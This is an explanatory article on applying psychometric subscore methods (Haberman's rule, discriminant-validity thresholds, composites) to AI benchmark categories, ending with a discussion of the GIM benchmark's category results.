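Suppose a subscore has a reliability of 0.70 and the total has a reliability of 0.95. If their true scores correlate at 0.9, the total explains 0.9² × 0.95 = 0.77 of the variance in true subscores. The subscore itself explains 0.70, so it is not worth reporting. If the true scores correlate at 0.8, the total explains only 0.61, and the subscore is worth reporting.

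On the full teachers' exam, with 30 questions per subject, only mathematics passes.

| Subject | Variance explained by subscore | Variance explained by total |
|---|---|---|
| Reading and language arts | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Mathematics | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| Social studies | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Science | 0.72 | 0.79 |

A publisher can also combine the two estimates. Sinharay and colleagues give the example of a candidate who scores 12 in mathematics, where the average is 19.4, but whose total is only slightly below average. Her estimated true mathematics score is 13.1 from the mathematics score alone, 18.3 from the total alone, and 14.4 from the best combination of the two. In all four subjects, the combined estimates explain more variance than either source alone, with proportions between 0.79 and 0.87.

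Combined estimates are harder to explain to candidates, who may object that their reading score depends partly on their mathematics. With AI models, they also pull the scores of specialised models towards the typical profile, so a mathematics model's history score would go up because its mathematics is good.

### How often real subscores pass

Sinharay (2010), in *When Can Subscores Be Expected To Have Added Value?*, concluded that subscores must meet strict standards of reliability and correlation to have added value. In 16 of the 25 tests he surveyed, all of them in use, no subscore had added value, although the publishers were reporting subscores for several of these tests. In the other nine, which averaged at least 24 questions per subscore, only some subscores had added value. His simulations suggest that to have added value, a subscore needs roughly 20 questions and a noise-corrected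 correlation with other subscores below about 0.85.

A subscore based on many questions can still fail. One reading test for fifth-grade pupils had 55 vocabulary questions and 18 comprehension questions, and the two subscores had reliabilities of 0.85 and 0.59. Their corrected correlation is 0.65 / √(0.85 × 0.59) = 0.92, although the uncorrected 0.65 seems low enough for two separate skills. Neither subscore passes, because its reliability is lower than the share of variance in true scores that the total score explains, which is 0.87 for vocabulary and 0.78 for comprehension.

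Feinberg and Wainer (2014), in *A Simple Equation to Predict a Subscore’s Value*, offer a shortcut for deciding in advance:

value = 1.15 + 0.51 × reliability − 0.67 × corrected correlation with the rest of the test

A result above 1 means that the subscore should have added value. They report that the shortcut agrees with Haberman's rule for all 12 subscores on two professional exams, but the agreement depends on rounding to one decimal place. Two subscores on the second exam narrowly pass Haberman's rule, yet their unrounded results are 0.99 and 0.98, just below the shortcut's threshold. The shortcut is therefore useful for clear cases but unreliable when the result is close to 1.

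Gorney and Sinharay (2024) found in *Added Value of Subscores for Tests With Polytomous Items* that subscores have added value more often when questions allow partial credit. The way answers are divided into subscores also matters. *Constructing Subscores That Add Validity* describes a reading test on which 625 pupils received subscores for the types of wrong answer they chose. These subscores had added value and improved predictions of which pupils would fail a statewide test. This is mildly encouraging for benchmarks that classify a model's errors, but not for those that classify only the questions.

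When subscores don't meet the standard for reporting, Sinharay and colleagues suggest combining some of them, for instance merging "Physics: theory" and "Physics: applications" into "Physics". The aim is to get a score reliable enough to report, even though it is defined more broadly. ScholScan merged categories to identify the skills behind them, which requires much stronger evidence.

### Applying the rule to benchmarks

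If a benchmark has many categories that are equally reliable and equally correlated, then under Haberman's rule a category is worth reporting roughly when its reliability exceeds its noise-corrected correlation with the other categories. The corrected correlation is the observed correlation divided by the reliability, so the reliability has to exceed the square root of the observed correlation. With ScholScan's average correlation of 0.77, a category would need a reliability of about 0.88.

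Benchmark categories can satisfy the rule even when they correlate so highly that exam subscores would fail it. The 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro have an average correlation of 0.95, so a subject needs a reliability of about 0.975 to pass. With about 860 questions per subject and a standard deviation of 15 percentage points in models' true scores, the reliability is about 0.987, so a typical subject passes. Estimating a model's true subject score from the total would give a typical error of 2.8 points, compared with 1.7 points when using the subject score itself.

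That improvement of about one point is small for most models but could be large for a specialised one. In *Identifying Examinees Who Possess Distinct and Reliable Subscores*, Rios (2016) looked for individual examinees whose subscores are informative even though subscores have no added value for the whole sample.

The result also depends on which models are included. Suppose a benchmark has two categories, and each true score is the sum of a general part and a category-specific part. The specific parts have a standard deviation of 5 points, and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 7.

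| Standard deviation of general part | Variance explained by category score | Variance explained by total | Worth reporting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 points (varied models) | 0.84 | 0.86 | No |
| 5 points (similar models) | 0.51 | 0.45 | Yes |

The same two categories can fail the rule for separate reporting when models vary widely in strength and pass it when models are similar, even though category scores are less reliable among similar models. Someone choosing between models of similar strength may therefore need category scores that a full leaderboard could omit.

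Test publishers usually have thousands of candidates, but many benchmark studies have a few dozen models. *Added Value of Subscores* (2026) notes that Haberman's method doesn't account for sampling variability, and Sinharay (2019) showed how to add statistical tests. If researchers estimated a reliability of 0.70 by correlating two sets of questions across 30 models, the 95% confidence interval would run from 0.45 to 0.85. That range includes both 0.61 and 0.77, the values that led to opposite decisions in the worked examples.

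Related models make the estimate even less certain. Researchers could resample whole model families, as Desai and colleagues did for their correlations, and report how often each category passes. They would also need to consider errors that affect several categories at once. For example, a judge that favours one model's writing style raises that model's scores in every category, and the rule counts the increase as real performance.

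### Thresholds for calling two categories distinct

Haberman's rule tests whether a separate score is useful, and a score can fail that test even if it measures something distinct. *Polish translation and validation of the student satisfaction and self-confidence in learning scale*, a 2026 study of 827 healthcare students, found that a model with separate factors for satisfaction and self-confidence fitted the answers better than a one-factor model. Yet the total score explained more of the variance in each than the separate subscale did, 0.80 against 0.71 for satisfaction and 0.90 against 0.71 for self-confidence.

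Several other rules concern whether two measures are distinct. Rönkkö and Cho (2022), in *An Updated Guideline for Assessing Discriminant Validity*, say that two measures have discriminant validity if their correlation, corrected for measurement error, is low enough to regard them as measuring distinct concepts. The rules differ in how they estimate that correlation and what they compare it with.

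| Rule | Calculation | Evidence that two categories are distinct | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation | Observed correlation / √(product of the reliabilities) | Below 0.85 or 0.90 | Accurate reliabilities and independent errors |
| Heterotrait-monotrait ratio | Average correlation between categories / √(product of the average correlations within each) | Below 0.85 or 0.90 | All questions measure their category equally well |
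| Test of a perfect correlation | Fit a two-factor model twice, once with the factors' correlation fixed at 1 | The fixed version fits significantly worse | A correct factor model and independent test-takers |
| Rönkkö and Cho's guideline | Upper end of the 95% interval for the factors' correlation | Below 0.8 | The same as for the test of a perfect correlation |

In *Improving the Discriminant Validation of Multi-Item Scales*, Pieters, Baumgartner and Pieters (2025) prefer to estimate the correlation with a factor model rather than correct it for noise afterwards, because the model's fit can reveal systematic errors as well as random ones.

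If questions correlate at 0.60 on average within one category, 0.50 within another, and 0.45 between the two, the heterotrait-monotrait ratio is 0.45 / √(0.60 × 0.50) = 0.82, just below the usual thresholds. Rönkkö and Cho prove that this ratio is a corrected correlation that uses one particular estimate of reliability.

The estimate is poor when some questions measure their category much better than others. In simulations with very uneven questions, a true correlation of 0.90 was estimated at 0.99 on average. Benchmark questions are often uneven in this way, so using the ratio could lead to too many mergers.

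Even an accurate ratio can fail to reveal a separate skill. In the invented example, reasoning tests drew on a skill that knowledge tests did not. The average correlations were 0.81 within knowledge, 0.58 within reasoning and 0.63 between them. The ratio is 0.92, so a rule that merges categories above 0.90 would merge these two.

Testing for a perfect correlation has the opposite problem in large samples. With enough test-takers, a correlation of 0.98 will be significantly different from 1, although few people would call the two scores distinct. An analyst who treated thousands of leaderboard entries as independent would find nearly every pair of categories distinct by this standard.

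Rönkkö and Cho therefore replace the yes-or-no test with four bands based on the upper end of the confidence interval. Below 0.8 there is no evidence of a problem, from 0.8 to 0.9 the problem is marginal, from 0.9 to 1 it is moderate, and at 1 or above it is severe. They base these limits on what researchers in their field usually accept, and they advise adjusting them to the case.

Small samples often put a correlation in the wrong band. In simulations with a true correlation of 0.8, the interval did not exclude 0.9 in 79% of runs with 50 test-takers and 7% of runs with 1,000. With 30 independent models and error-free scores, the interval would fall entirely below 0.8 only if the observed correlation were below about 0.62.

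The bands also put the burden of proof on anyone who claims that two measures are distinct. If the upper end of the interval is 1, the data cannot separate the two categories, but this may only be because the study has few models. To justify a merger, researchers should look at the lower end. With 30 models, the lower end reaches 0.9 only if the correlation is at least 0.95. If the correlation is between 0.62 and 0.95, a study of this size cannot make a good case for either keeping the categories separate or merging them.

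A correlation threshold can't determine whether to merge two categories unless we also know what their scores mean. Rönkkö and Cho describe two thermometers, one that works only above freezing and one that works only below it. Their readings correlate at about 0.45, although both measure temperature. Two mathematics tests could also correlate weakly if the easy one distinguishes only among weak models and the hard one only among strong models. Conversely, biological sex and gender identity can correlate above 0.99 in a population and still be different concepts with different causes.

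### Skills and composites

All the rules about distinctness assume that the questions in a category reflect something in common. If a category measures algebra skill, a model with more of that skill should do better on all the category's questions, so scores on those questions should correlate. Removing a few questions would make the category score noisier without changing what it measures.

Some useful scores combine measures that need not correlate. The Apgar score, which doctors use to assess newborn babies, adds up points for heart rate, breathing, muscle tone, reflexes and skin colour. It summarises a baby's condition rather than measuring one underlying trait. Dropping heart rate would therefore change what the score means, even if heart rate and breathing were highly correlated.

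A benchmark category can be a composite too. A "workplace safety" score might combine protecting private data, refusing to help with fraud and ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a document. The score should be judged by whether it covers the important risks and weights them sensibly. Weak correlations among the three parts would not invalidate it, and each part would still be needed even if the correlations were strong.

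Merging parts of a composite because they correlate can distort the weights of its parts. If researchers merge two of five equally weighted parts and weight the resulting four equally, each of the two merged parts falls from a fifth of the total to an eighth. Researchers also need a different estimate of reliability for a composite, such as agreement between two complete sets of tests, because the usual estimates count differences in scores among the parts as noise.

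Correlations between category scores don't show how difficult each category is on average. Suppose a hospital is comparing models for drafting letters and calculating drug doses. The models make errors in 2% to 6% of letters, and each model's error rate is three times as high for doses. The two categories would rank the models identically, but a merged error rate would hide how often the doses are wrong, which matters more to the hospital than badly worded letters. A single score might be enough to choose the best model, but not to decide whether it is safe to use.

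### GIM: views of a shared ability

*GIM* (Patel, Rezende and McClain, 2026) reports results by category without presenting each category as a separate skill. The benchmark, from Meta, has 820 problems that each require several kinds of reasoning. In one, a historian has a letter dated October 1955 with a ZIP code in its letterhead and asks which building hosted the meeting it describes. The model should notice that ZIP codes did not exist until 1963, so the letter is probably not genuine. A language model sorted the problems into seven primary categories, including logical reasoning, world knowledge and constraints.

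Patel and colleagues estimated an overall ability for each model at each thinking-time setting, and a separate ability for each category. Category abilities were typically within a few tenths of a point of the overall ability, on a scale where the models span about three points. The researchers say this is because a typical problem draws on several dimensions of reasoning. They call a category result "a differential lens on a shared ability" rather than a score on a separable sub-skill.

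This wording fits the evidence better than naming seven skills would, but similar scores can't prove a "shared ability." Models from developers with larger budgets could be better in all seven categories without relying on one ability. Some of the small differences between categories may also be more than noise. The 95% intervals for overall ability are about ±0.05. If each category carried a seventh of the information, its intervals would be about √7 times as wide, or ±0.13, so a difference of 0.3 could be real. But with seven categories and 47 reported settings, a few large differences would also arise by chance.

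Category results are still useful in GIM because the categories differ in difficulty and in how much longer thinking helps. Problems that mainly involve constraints, such as formatting requirements, tend to be easier than those that mainly involve reasoning. Moving from low to medium thinking raised ability by an average of 0.42 points in spatial and intuitive problems but only 0.17 in constraints. Moving from medium to high raised it by 0.26 in logical reasoning and about 0.12 in world knowledge. These figures could help someone decide how much computing time to pay for, even if the categories don't measure separate skills.

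### What each claim needs

Other benchmark papers could match their wording to their evidence in a similar way. Claims about correlated categories range from a description of the results to a theory about the models. Each claim in this table goes further than the one above it and needs additional evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| These categories ranked these models alike | The correlation, with the number of models and how the researchers chose them |
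| The categories would rank other models of this kind alike | A confidence interval that allows for related models, and preferably the same result in a new set of models |
| Separate scores add little to the total for models of this kind | The reliability of each category, and failure to pass Haberman's rule in nearly all resamples of model families |
| Scores cannot distinguish what these categories measure | A noise-corrected correlation whose whole interval is close to 1, among models of similar size and release date and with more than one answer format |
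| These categories measure one skill | Training that improves either category also improves the other in several base models, by more than better answer formatting would explain, together with evidence that models solve both kinds of problem in the same way |
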